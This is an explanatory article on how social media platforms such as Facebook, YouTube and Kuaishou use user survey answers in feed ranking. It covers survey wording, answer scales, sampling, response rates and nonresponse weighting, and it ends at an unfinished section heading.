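# Using User Survey Answers as Objectives for Content Ranking and Moderation

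## What it means to rank posts by survey answers

Social media and video platforms hold far more posts than anyone could look at, so each platform uses software to sort them separately for every user. The software mostly ranks posts by behaviour, putting first the ones it estimates a person will click, like or watch to the end. To rank by survey answers, the platform also asks a small sample of users what they thought of a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. It then trains a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered, and uses the estimates to move posts up or down. YouTube has done this since at least 2017 and Facebook since 2019.

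### From candidate posts to a ranking score

Suppose a user, Dana, opens an app on her lunch break. One post it could show her is a 40-second video of two neighbours shouting at each other over a parking space.

Meta, which owns Facebook, describes how Facebook's main Feed would handle it. The system first gathers recent posts from Dana's friends, her groups and the Pages she follows, leaving out anything that breaks the rules. More than a hundred prediction models then estimate how she would respond to each post, using signals such as how often she has commented on videos. The system combines these estimates into one number per post, sorts by that number, and then adds recommended posts and ads. A short-video feed draws on strangers' posts from the start, so a lightweight model must first narrow the pool to roughly 10 to 100 videos, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page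 last updated in June 2026.

The number is the ranking score, and it is usually a weighted sum of predictions. Most of the predictions concern engagement, which means anything a user does with a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. For a user u and a post x:

score(u, x) = w₁·p₁(u, x) + w₂·p₂(u, x) + …

Each p is the estimated probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform puts on that action. Platforms mostly keep the weights secret, but Twitter published some in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75 retweets.

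Some invented probabilities show the effect of weights like these. Suppose Dana has a 10% chance of liking the parking video, a 1% chance of reposting it, a 2% chance of replying, and a 0.5% chance of replying and getting an answer. The score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.54 + 0.375, or 0.975, and replies account for more than nine tenths of it. For a competing post, a guide to fixing a cold radiator, the chances might be 12% for a like, 2% for a repost, 1% for a reply, and 0.2% for a reply that gets an answer. The guide scores 0.50, so Dana sees the parking video first, even though she is more likely to like or repost the guide.

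Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a record of a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. The weights also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that Twitter had already changed its published file once.

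A survey answer can enter the same sum, but few views produce one. An item-level survey is a question about one particular post. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. That is under one answer for every 10,000 views. To score the remaining views, a platform needs a survey prediction model, which learns from the collected answers to estimate how users would answer for posts they weren't asked about.

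Suppose such a model gives Dana a 25% chance of calling the parking video worth her time and a 70% chance for the radiator guide. If the new term has a weight of 1, the video still ranks first, 1.225 to 1.20. With a weight of 2, the guide ranks first, 1.90 to 1.475. An outsider therefore learns very little from hearing that a platform "uses surveys in ranking", because whether the surveys change what users see depends on the weight. A platform can also use a low prediction for demotion, which means lowering a post's score so that fewer people see it, without removing it.

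### Why platforms ask

Engagement is a proxy, a measure that stands in for an outcome that is harder to observe, in this case whether Dana got anything of value from the post. YouTube found that both clicks and watch time can fail to reflect that value. It gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds fans talking in their bedrooms. Every click counted as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time to its signals, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they later wish they had skipped, and those hours count in full toward watch time.

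Single actions are ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues note that someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) adds that people sometimes engage with a post only to let a friend know they saw it. Dana might reply to the parking video to tell whoever posted it to take it down, and that reply would count as much as 54 likes under the weights above.

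Surveys also have a statistical advantage. A small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments, and organised groups can inflate them, whereas a platform can show a survey to a random sample of users. This advantage is limited because the platform can't control who answers. If the people who respond differ from those who scroll past, the results carry nonresponse bias.

The commercial reason is retention, meaning whether and how often users come back. Platforms measure it in daily users or in sessions (a session is one visit to the app or site). Engagement-based ranking does well on retention. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less. In a published 2020 experiment, time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.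 These tests somewhat overstate the benefit of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds also included quality terms and much else. Still, platforms can build a feed that people return to without using surveys, so the case for surveys has to be that people can return to a feed without being glad they did.

### When impulse and considered preference differ

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make that case with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will move the bowl out of reach. The guest's behavior fits both explanations, and a kind host who picks the wrong one when deciding whether to refill the bowl makes things worse. In the paper's model, the platform fails even though it aims only to make users happy, because it infers what they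 want from what they do.

The model splits the user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive. After each post it wants another with probability p, and when it does, the user stays without thinking about it. "System 2" is considered and looks ahead. It gets value v̄ from an average post, gives up W (whatever else the user could be doing) for each one, and after each post still wants more with probability q. Once system 2 has had enough, it can leave only when system 1 lets go. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S to system 2 are:

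T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the posts that came after them. If S would be negative, system 2 never opens the app.

Suppose v̄ is 3 and W is 1, so that each wanted post is worth a net 2. With q at 0.8, Dana wants five posts on average. With p at 0.9, she views nine more on impulse, each a net loss of 1. She sees fourteen posts in total, for a net gain of 1. If the content instead has no pull on system 1 (p = 0) and a q of 13/14, she also sees fourteen posts, but she wants all of them and her net gain is 28. The platform observes a session of fourteen posts in both cases.

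The outcome gets worse if the platform then experiments by holding q at 0.8 and raising p. Sessions grow longer until p passes 10/11, when S turns negative and Dana deletes the app. The longest sessions come at p = 10/11, where her benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that this is one of only two ways for the most engaging content to be worse for the user than the best content. In the other, the most engaging content holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per post, like a string of instructional videos when a single short one would have been enough.

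Maximising engagement still comes close to maximising benefit if no content has much pull on system 1 and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content salad. In their model, a platform cannot tell chips from salad by session length, but the model includes no data on how much of any real feed is chips. It also counts only system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a value judgement. Someone who thinks it is fine to want ten idle minutes of other people's quarrels will find the fourteen-post session less troubling.

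Kleinberg and colleagues treat surveys mainly as a diagnostic. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. It can also plot satisfaction against session length. If impulse outlasts interest (p greater than q), satisfaction must fall once sessions pass some length. Or it can ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with the time they do spend, since the gap is a measure of p. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that surveys cannot be the only measure of satisfaction, because platforms get orders of magnitude fewer answers than clicks. They also consider minimising regret a poor goal in itself, because a user who never opens the app has no regret about using it.

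Platforms have mostly instead used the few survey answers they collect to predict answers for every post, then optimised for those predictions. This is a bolder use than the diagnostic one and needs its own evidence. The model raises two doubts about it. First, the model's benefit comes from a whole session, while an item-level survey covers one post. Dana could honestly call each of fourteen clips fine and still resent the half hour spent watching them. Second, the impulsive self may be the one that answers. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta defended Facebook's surveys in 2021 partly because they largely happen outside the immediate reaction to a post. Kuaishou's question, by contrast, appears while the video is still playing, once the user has watched seven seconds or half of it.

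### Surveys, controls and quality measures

Item-level answers are easy to confuse with three other things that platforms collect.

A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience, satisfaction or wellbeing. For example, it might ask Dana to rate her time on the app today, or whether anyone bullied her there in the past week. It can detect harms that no question about a single post would find, but the answers aren't linked to specific posts, so a model can't learn directly from them that the parking video was the problem.

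User controls are settings and buttons that change what a person sees later, such as unfollow, block, and "show less". They are always available, whereas a survey question appears only when the platform chooses to show it. Platforms have used "see more" and "see less" both as survey options and as controls. Few people use controls other than following, and most workshop platforms put usage of these in single-digit percentages. Defaults also have a large effect. In an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

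A quality measure is a score for a post that does not depend on the viewer, such as a rating for misinformation, spam or clickbait. The parking video would get the same clickbait score whether Dana or her brother watched it. YouTube trains models on the judgments of human evaluators to produce such scores, and gives them priority over viewer satisfaction. It does not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even to a viewer who would be delighted with it. Item-level survey answers also become a quality measure when a platform averages them over everyone who saw a post, as with Facebook's question about whether a post was good or bad for the world.

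### Four meanings of "optimise"

A company that says it optimises for survey answers could mean any of four things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish as levels of objective.

| Level | What the platform does with the metric | A survey version |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Tracks it as a headline number for a team or the whole firm | Share of users who say they are satisfied with the app |
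| Holdout goal | Compares users who received the past 6 to 12 months of changes with those who did not | Difference in satisfaction between the two groups |
| Launch test | Checks it for a week or two before releasing a change | Difference in "worth your time" answers |
| Term in the ranking score | Multiplies a prediction by a weight, for every post and viewer | Estimated chance that Dana calls the parking video worth her time |

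The middle two rows depend on experiments. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a system and compares the results. A holdout is a random group that stays on the old system, often for months, so that the platform can measure the effects of its changes. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms keep no holdout for longer than a business quarter.

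A platform can use surveys at one level, such as its ranking score, and a different measure at another, such as the company's overall goal. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new models before launch, which doesn't require a survey term in the score. Arab News described the opposite arrangement at YouTube in 2017, where the ranking system was newly built around predicted satisfaction but the company's chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) presents a survey prediction as an input to the final score and offers gains in retention as proof that it works. In that design, the company values a survey answer for its predictive validity, meaning how well it forecasts a later outcome such as the user returning the next day, regardless of whether the user was right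 to be satisfied.

### How the practice spread

YouTube launched its satisfaction ranking in January 2017, and late that year Arab News reported that the company was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had seen in the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the worst" to "one of the best". The company shifted some emphasis to these surveys from thumbs up and thumbs down. By 2021 it had described a metric called "valued watchtime", which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. It had also described a model that predicts ratings for viewers who didn't give one.

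On 16 May 2019, Facebook announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) that it would use surveys to work out which friends people felt closest to and which links they found worth their time. It added questions about Pages and groups two weeks later, and in August it extended the "worth your time" predictions to photos and videos. In July 2020 it began using surveys, together with hides and reports, to show people less of what they did not want. The 2021 expansion that Gupta announced added tests of whether people found a post inspirational and whether they wanted more or fewer posts on a topic such as cooking or politics.

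At the 2024 workshop, five of the seven platforms said they already used item-level surveys. Newer evidence comes mostly from video. A YouTube manager told Search Engine Journal readers in 2025 that the company still judges satisfaction partly by survey responses. Kuaishou uses its questionnaire model in production, and Meta described its model for Reels in January 2026. In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta paper from 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tried asking people whether they expected to return for more posts like the one they had just seen.

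Sources differ on how common this is. Arcamona and colleagues, several of them Instagram policy staff, called surveys a "now-common" method in 2023. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, looking at a wider range of services in or after 2025, found their use as ranking signals "far from pervasive", which it attributed to the effort of writing good questions, noisy answers and the risk of annoying people. Both can be right, because the workshop drew large platforms with an interest in the subject, and "using" a survey could refer to any row of the table above. Some large platforms don't rank by survey answers. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes the score as a weighted combination of engagement probabilities.

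Survey terms seem to be minor even where they exist. Facebook sorts its Feed predictions into three groups by how well they indicate value, and "worth your time" appears to fall in the middle group, below clicks, shares and viewing time. Meta wrote in January 2026 that a high survey prediction gives a reel a "modest boost". Its June 2026 page on Reels lists ten of the significant predictions used in ranking, from how long a person will watch to whether they will hide the video, and none of the ten is a predicted survey answer.

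## Writing the survey question

The wording of a survey question determines which posts the survey term moves, and the term's weight limits how far it can move them. Dana might honestly report that the parking video matched her interests, that it wasn't worth her time, and that it would make other people angry. If a platform collects only one of these answers, its feed will depend on which one it collects.

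### What to ask about

Most questions in use concern the viewer's own reaction to a post, but they cover different parts of that reaction. Meta asks people on Reels how far a video matches their interests. It counts audio, production style, mood and motivation as part of this, so Dana could say a video matches her interests because she enjoys shaky footage of strangers arguing, even if parking bores her. Kuaishou asks whether the viewer is satisfied. Li and colleagues preferred this to asking about interests, which they regard as fairly long-term, or about values, because they wanted to record the viewer's experience of the current video.

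Facebook's question about whether a post was worth someone's time takes into account what else the person could have been doing, which is the W in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A 40-second clip takes so little time that almost anything can pass. The inspiration surveys that Gupta announced in 2021 were meant to capture effects outside the app, such as when a photo of a national park gets someone to spend more time in nature. These surveys don't rule out false content, since a false story about a miracle cure can also inspire people.

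TikTok runs separate surveys about enjoyment and harm. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that asks whether users liked a video they recently watched, and another that asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" to the suitability question gets a second page asking why, with reasons that include sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy and uninteresting. TikTok needs the second page to distinguish dull videos from hateful ones, since users can answer "no" for either reason. Users who have learned that "no" leads to more questions have a small incentive to answer "yes".

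The table compares wordings that platforms have used or tried.

| What the platform wants to know | Wording | Reported by | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Bakhshi and colleagues | Whether the viewer is glad to have watched |
| Satisfaction | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Li and colleagues | What the viewer could have done instead |
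| Time well spent | "Was this video worth your time?" | Bakhshi and colleagues | Whether twenty more like it would be |
| Intention to return | How likely the user is "to return to [Platform] to view more posts like this" | Bakhshi and colleagues | Whether returning would do the viewer any good |
| Harm to oneself | "Does this post make you angry?" | Cunningham and colleagues | Whether the anger is justified, or unwelcome |
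| Harm to others | "Do you think this post would make people angry?" | Cunningham and colleagues | Which people, and how the viewer felt |
| Effect on the world | "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Cunningham and colleagues | Whether this viewer wants to see it |

Answers to these questions only partly overlap. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues ran the interest, time and return questions as separate surveys on the same video feed. They averaged each user's answers for each type of content and correlated the averages. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Intention to return and "worth your time" therefore share about 40% of their variation (0.63 squared). Some of the remaining 60% is surely noise, because an average of a few answers is unreliable.

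Noise doesn't easily explain the differences between topics, though. For motivation, learning and DIY videos, intention to return followed "worth your time" (0.69) more closely than interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the order reversed, with 0.65 for interest and 0.51 for "worth your time". Replacing a platform's interest question with "worth your time" would probably affect celebrity clips and repair guides differently, even if the average score stayed the same.

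### Asking about "you" or about "people"

Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues recorded had often seen answers change significantly when they asked whether a post would make "people" angry instead of whether it made "you" angry. They had seen the same kind of change when they asked "Is this post good for the world?" instead of "Do you like this post?"

The usual reason for asking about other people is to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, notes that people understate their drug use, tax evasion and racial bias, and may overstate how often they go to church. Dana may not want to admit that a stranger's parking dispute annoyed her, but she can say without embarrassment that it would annoy "people". If so, the indirect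 question gets a more candid answer about her own reaction than the direct question would.

People can also sincerely believe that others react differently from themselves. Pew Research Center's *10 facts about teens and social media* reports that in an autumn 2024 survey of US teenagers, 48% said social media has a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said this of themselves. Reluctance to admit harm could account for part of that gap. *New data*, a Techno Sapiens newsletter article on the results, suggests that teenagers may be repeating what adults tell them about their generation, even if they don't see the harm in their own lives. It also suggests that the platforms may have got worse and that teenagers may be noticing the effects on their friends. The survey asked about social media as a whole, so it can't show how large the gap would be for a single post, but it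 gives a reason to doubt that an answer about "people" is always a disguised answer about oneself.

Dana can therefore honestly give opposite answers to the two anger questions about the parking video. She finds it funny, so it doesn't make her angry, but she expects it to infuriate her brother, who has fought over a parking space for years.

Changing "you" to "people" also changes what the prediction means. Whether a post makes "you" angry depends on the viewer, so a model can learn a personal answer for Dana. If the question is whether the post would make "people" angry, the answer should be much the same whoever responds, so the survey becomes a poll about the post and the prediction is close to a measure of quality. If the platform demotes the video on that basis, Dana loses something she enjoyed because she expected others to dislike it. That may be justified if the video spreads quarrels,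 but the platform can't then say it gave Dana what she asked for. "People" is also vague. A report on an employer who withheld wages would make many people angry, but few of them would want the platform to hide it. A platform may even choose an indirect wording because the answers match a policy it already has.

### Choosing the answer options

On a five-point scale, most answers are 4 or 5, so they don't help much in choosing between two posts. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that other answers are hard to get, and that "worth your time" in particular sets a low bar and does little to distinguish a post that was somewhat worth the time from one that was very much worth it.

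One remedy is to add more options at the favourable end of the scale. A YouTube survey from 2018 offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five options are favourable, so the scale separates people who would all have picked 4 or 5 on an ordinary one. However, "not good" has to cover everything from a slightly dull video to a hateful one. Such a scale can help a platform choose what to promote, but it is poorly suited to deciding what to demote. Its scores also can't be compared with those from other scales, because "good" is the second-lowest answer.

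Scores also run high when people volunteer their ratings. In 2009, YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of its videos had five stars, because viewers used the stars as a "seal of approval" for great videos and were indifferent to lesser ones. Gruber (2017), a technology blogger, cited those figures to support Netflix's switch from five stars to thumbs up or down. Readers objected that some people rate carefully and want to say whether they liked something a little or a lot. Gruber replied that most people don't rate that carefully. His point is fair for volunteered ratings but weaker for surveys, which also reach people who would never rate a video unprompted.

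Platforms that use a five-point scale often reduce the answers to two categories before training a model. Meta says this makes its survey answers about interest easier to model and less noisy. The result depends heavily on which category the middle answers go into. If 30 of 100 people rate a post 4 or 5, 60 rate it 3, and 10 rate it 1 or 2, then 90% of the answers are positive when a 3 counts as positive, but only 30% are when it counts as negative.

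- YouTube's "valued watchtime" counts only four and five stars, so 30% of the ratings are favourable.
- Bakhshi and colleagues drop the 3s when they train their model on the return question, which leaves 30 favourable answers out of 40, or 75%.
- TikTok's model for its three-option survey predicts "I don't like it" and merges "Neither like nor dislike it" with "I like it". Under that rule, 10% dislike the post and the other 90% count as the same.

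These people are mostly indifferent, yet their answers can look like weak approval, strong approval or an absence of complaints. The 75% is the easiest to misread because it is the share of favourable answers among people who took a side. Bakhshi and colleagues dropped the 3s because including them lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how reliably it ranks favourable answers above unfavourable ones, by 2.3%. All three rules also discard strength of feeling, so a post that delighted 30 people counts the same as one that mildly pleased them.

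The meaning of the middle option varies between surveys. On the return question it is "neither likely nor unlikely", which is neutral. On Meta's "worth your time" scale, which runs from "completely" to "not at all", it is "somewhat", which is mild praise, so a platform that dropped the middle answers would discard favourable ones. Kuaishou's third option, "uncertain", is for people who lack confidence in their own judgement, including those with no moderate opinion to report.

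### How much wording and order matter

Pollsters have measured wording effects by asking random halves of a sample different versions of a question. In 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured military action in Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% favoured it. The drop is perhaps unsurprising, since the added words introduced a new consideration. In a 2005 poll, both versions described the same act, but 51% favoured a law that let doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives" and 44% favoured one that let doctors "assist" them "in committing suicide".

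These questions are political, and wording might affect answers about a 40-second video less, or more, but the results still give platforms a reason to keep wording fixed. In its account of its Reels survey, Meta words the question both as "How well does this video match your interests?" and as "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The difference may be harmless, but if Meta changed the wording between two periods, it could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in its feed. Pew advises using identical wording for any comparison over time.

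Pew also warns against asking about two things at once. Meta's return question comes close to this because it combines coming back to the platform with wanting more posts of the same kind. Dana opens the app every day to message her family, so she might answer "very likely" out of habit. She might also find the radiator guide completely worth her time but be unlikely to return for more because her radiator now works. The fairly high correlation between returning and time well spent for learning and DIY videos suggests that many people don't answer this way, though it doesn't show how many do.

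Earlier questions can affect later answers. In a December 2008 Pew survey, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just been asked about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% if they had not. Feed surveys usually start with a single question, so only posts come before it. A sad or infuriating post just before the survey could plausibly shift answers too. Showing the survey at random points in the feed spreads this influence across posts but does not remove it.

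The order of the options also matters, because people filling in a survey on their own tend to choose from the top of the list. Pew shuffles options that have no natural order, but it generally keeps graded scales in sequence and reverses them for some respondents. Bakhshi and colleagues report using a "randomized response order" on a graded scale, which could mean that they reversed the scale for half of the users, as is usual, or that they shuffled all five options. Shuffling would have placed "unlikely" between "very likely" and "likely" for some users, and some of the answers would be mistakes.

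A platform can settle many of these doubts with a split-ballot experiment, which is an A/B test of the question itself. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes several that the research organisation NORC ran to compare question wordings, option wordings and option orders. Platforms can do this more precisely than most pollsters because they can collect more answers. Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to the return question, and dividing those between two wordings would have given a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points on the difference. A split ballot can't show which version people understood correctly, so someone has to talk to respondents to find that out.

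### How Meta tested its return question

Before launching the survey, Bakhshi and colleagues held think-aloud interviews of about 30 minutes each with eight people in the United States. Half were women, and half used the platform actively. Two were aged 18 to 24, four were 25 to 40, and two were 41 to 65. The interviewers checked four steps that a person goes through to answer a question:

- Comprehension: "What does this question mean to you?"
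- Retrieval, meaning whether the person had the right video in mind: "What specific content were you thinking about?"
- Judgement: "How did you decide on your rating?"
- Choosing an option: "Was it easy to select from the provided options?"

The paper reports 87.5% for two different results. One is the average agreement between raters on the key comprehension items. The other is the share of participants, seven out of eight, who consistently distinguished the return question from the interest and "worth your time" questions.

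Eight interviews are a reasonable way to catch common misunderstandings. If 30% of people misread a question in the same way, the chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen people will do so is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If only 10% misread it, the chance falls to 57%. Eight interviews are far too few to estimate what share of users understand the question. Even if the participants had been a random sample, seven out of eight understanding it would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

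The interviews also show very little about the other countries. Meta ran the survey in 18 countries and checked its translations by having them translated back. Back-translation can reveal that a word has changed its meaning, but not whether people in each country are equally ready to choose "very likely", or whether "return" makes sense to someone who rarely closes the app. Eight interviews in every country would have taken 72 hours, which is little time compared with the effort of collecting tens of thousands of survey answers. Meta could also check whether the answers predict behaviour about equally well in each country, since a result pooled across all 18 could hide a few where the question failed.

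Large samples allow other checks, but these are hard to interpret. At Kuaishou, viewers who chose "satisfied" had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and those who chose "dissatisfied" had engaged less. Li and colleagues take this strong link as evidence that their question works. Bakhshi and colleagues found only a weak link between intention to return and every engagement signal they examined, which they take as evidence that their question adds something new. Both readings are reasonable, but the link would also be weak if people answered at random, and strong if the question merely duplicated the like button. Of these checks, only the interviews give direct evidence of what people thought they were answering.

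### One video, three questions

Suppose a platform trains a separate model for each of Meta's three questions and applies the cut-offs that Bakhshi and colleagues set for the return question. The platform boosts a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, demotes it if the chance is below 0.38, and otherwise keeps its score unchanged.

Dana has watched many clips of people quarrelling, so the interest model predicts a 0.80 chance that she will answer favourably about the parking video, and the platform boosts it. Users with similar habits are divided over whether they would return for more posts like this one, so the return model predicts 0.55, and the platform leaves the video where its engagement score put it. The "worth your time" model still predicts 0.25, so the platform demotes the video.

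In this example, the cut-offs matter as much as the wording. Bakhshi and colleagues chose theirs to fit the answers to the return question, and a platform that asked about time well spent would need to set its own. If it moved the lower cut-off from 0.38 to 0.20, Dana's video would not be demoted under any of the three questions.

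## Deciding who is asked and correcting for who answers

Dana will probably never see a survey about the parking video. The platform can choose at random whom to ask, but it can only try to correct afterwards for who answers.

### Users, views and skipped posts

Suppose Dana watches 14 videos a day and her brother watches 140. If the platform picks views at random, it is ten times as likely to ask him as her. If it picks users at random, they have the same chance. A sample of views suits a model that scores views, but it would mislead a company that wants to know what share of its users are satisfied. For its Reels survey, Meta picks viewing sessions at random, so people who open the app often are more likely to be asked.

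Bakhshi and colleagues showed Meta's return question at random positions in the feed, regardless of whether the user had watched, engaged with or skipped the video. They also stratified the sample by activity, drawing active and less active users separately so that neither group could dominate the sample.

Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched seven seconds or half of the video, because Li and colleagues want answers based on a meaningful viewing experience. This is reasonable, since someone who left after one second can hardly judge whether the video was satisfying. But the rule also excludes many of the people who liked the video least. Suppose 100 people get the parking video, 60 swipe it away at once, and 30 of the other 40 are satisfied. Surveying the 40 who stayed would give a satisfaction rate of 75%. If the 60 would all have said no, the rate for everyone is 30%. A model trained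 on the 40 has no answers about quickly skipped videos, even though a large part of the ranking score's purpose is to avoid showing people such videos.

Meta's design has gaps too. Users can answer only about videos the feed has shown them, so the platform collects few answers about the kinds of video it currently ranks low. And someone who closes the app in disgust halfway through a video doesn't see the question that would have followed it.

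### Timing and survey fatigue

Meta's return question appears right after the video, with a playable thumbnail above it in case the viewer has forgotten what they saw. Asking this soon limits memory errors but interrupts people while they are using the app.

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of interrupting LinkedIn members by comparing those who could get an in-app survey with those who couldn't. Business metrics consistently dropped in the short term among members who could get one, but the drops disappeared in the medium and long term as long as LinkedIn left enough time between surveys. For email surveys, LinkedIn waited at least 30 days before sending the same member any other survey, and 90 days before repeating the same one.

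Rest periods like these can bias a random sample. Very active members are eligible more often, so the company surveys them sooner and then has to leave them alone. The members still available are increasingly light users. LinkedIn therefore divided its members at random into far more than 90 groups and surveyed a new group each day. Each day's sample is then a fresh cross-section of members, and no group is surveyed again too soon.

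Surveys that follow a particular action, such as a search, have the opposite problem. If LinkedIn samples a share r of the people who search each day, a member who searches on n days of the month has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of being selected. With r at 1%, someone who searches on 20 days has an 18% chance, and someone who searches once has a 1% chance. LinkedIn therefore counted only each member's first search of the month. This gives everyone who searches the same chance, but most of the answers arrive in the first few days of the month, when a single news event could skew them.

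### Why random surveys are harder to manipulate

Users can like or report any post they see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and others, which found that some Twitter users reported tweets and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms respond by limiting how much likes and reports count, or by scoring how much they trust each user. People organising to influence a random survey can answer only when the platform selects them.

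Suppose 500 people try to suppress a post that a million people see. If they all report it, the platform receives 500 reports, which may be many times the usual number. If the platform instead surveys 0.5% of views, as Kuaishou does, it shows about 5,000 surveys, only two or three of them to members of the group.

Low response rates weaken this protection, because the organisers will answer every survey they get, while perhaps 2% of other people will. The organisers then give two or three answers and everyone else gives about 100, so a group that makes up 0.05% of the viewers supplies about 2% of the answers. If only 10,000 people see the post, the platform shows 50 surveys. The group can still expect to get two or three of them, while everyone else together returns about one answer. Random surveys therefore protect widely seen posts far better than obscure ones. Organisers can also improve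 their odds of being surveyed by replaying the post, unless the platform limits how often it asks the same person.

People can also influence each other without organising. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Renmin University of China and Kuaishou, points out that people who press "like" may be following the crowd, since they add to likes that are already there. People who answer a survey don't know what others said.

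### How few people answer

Published response rates are mostly below 2%, including Kuaishou's. The rate for LinkedIn's in-app survey was about 0.6%. *Surveys without Questions* (2020) reports less than 1% for pop-up surveys on company websites, and adds that firms often ignore the difference between the few customers who rate and the many who don't. Duan and colleagues quote averages of 0.75% for online surveys and 4.4% for surveys by post. Bakhshi and colleagues say how many answers they collected but not how many surveys Meta showed, so outsiders can't tell how selective the group of respondents was.

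Academic systems have the same trouble. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that has emailed personalised selections of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Its subscribers have agreed to be research subjects, and its weekly survey is short, covering different topics over a five-week cycle and asking one question per measure. Even so, the paper reports "very low engagement" with the survey, and the researchers are looking into incentives. Payment would probably bring in more answers, though some would come from people who want the money and barely read the question.

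### Nonresponse bias and weighting

A low response rate does no harm to the average if the people who answer are a random subset. Their answers would be noisy but right on average. The damage depends on how they differ from everyone else, as Duan and colleagues' formula shows:

true average − respondents' average = (1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ)

Here r is the response rate, μᵣ is the average among people who answer, and μₙ is the average among those who don't. When r is close to zero, the bias is almost as large as the difference between the two averages. At LinkedIn, US members who were actively looking for jobs answered six times as often as other members (0.96% against 0.16%). They also scored the app 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100, where the score is the percentage of enthusiastic members minus the percentage of unhappy ones.

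A hypothetical platform with 10,000 users shows how to correct for differences in response rates. Heavy users make up 20% of users, and 80% of them are satisfied, while 10% answer the survey. Light users make up the other 80%, and half of them are satisfied, while 2% answer.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 1,600 | 4,000 | 5,600 |
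| Replies | 200 | 160 | 360 |
| Satisfied replies | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Weight per reply | 10 | 50 | |

The true satisfaction rate is 56%, but 240 of the 360 users who replied are satisfied, so the raw estimate is 67%. Propensity weighting gives more weight to answers from the kinds of users who are less likely to reply. Each answer's weight is 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability of a reply, so each heavy user's answer stands for 10 people and each light user's answer for 50. The weighted number of satisfied users is 160 × 10 + 80 × 50, or 5,600, out of a weighted total of 10,000, which gives the true rate of 56%.

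The correction makes the estimate noisier because it gives more weight to the 160 light users who replied. By a standard approximation, the 360 weighted answers are about as precise as 238 unweighted ones.

A platform can use the same weights to train its survey prediction model, so that a mistake about a light user's answer counts five times as much as a mistake about a heavy user's. Zhang and colleagues used weights of this kind to train a satisfaction model on Kuaishou data, and their recommendations got worse when they left the weights out.

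### Meta's balance test and trimming

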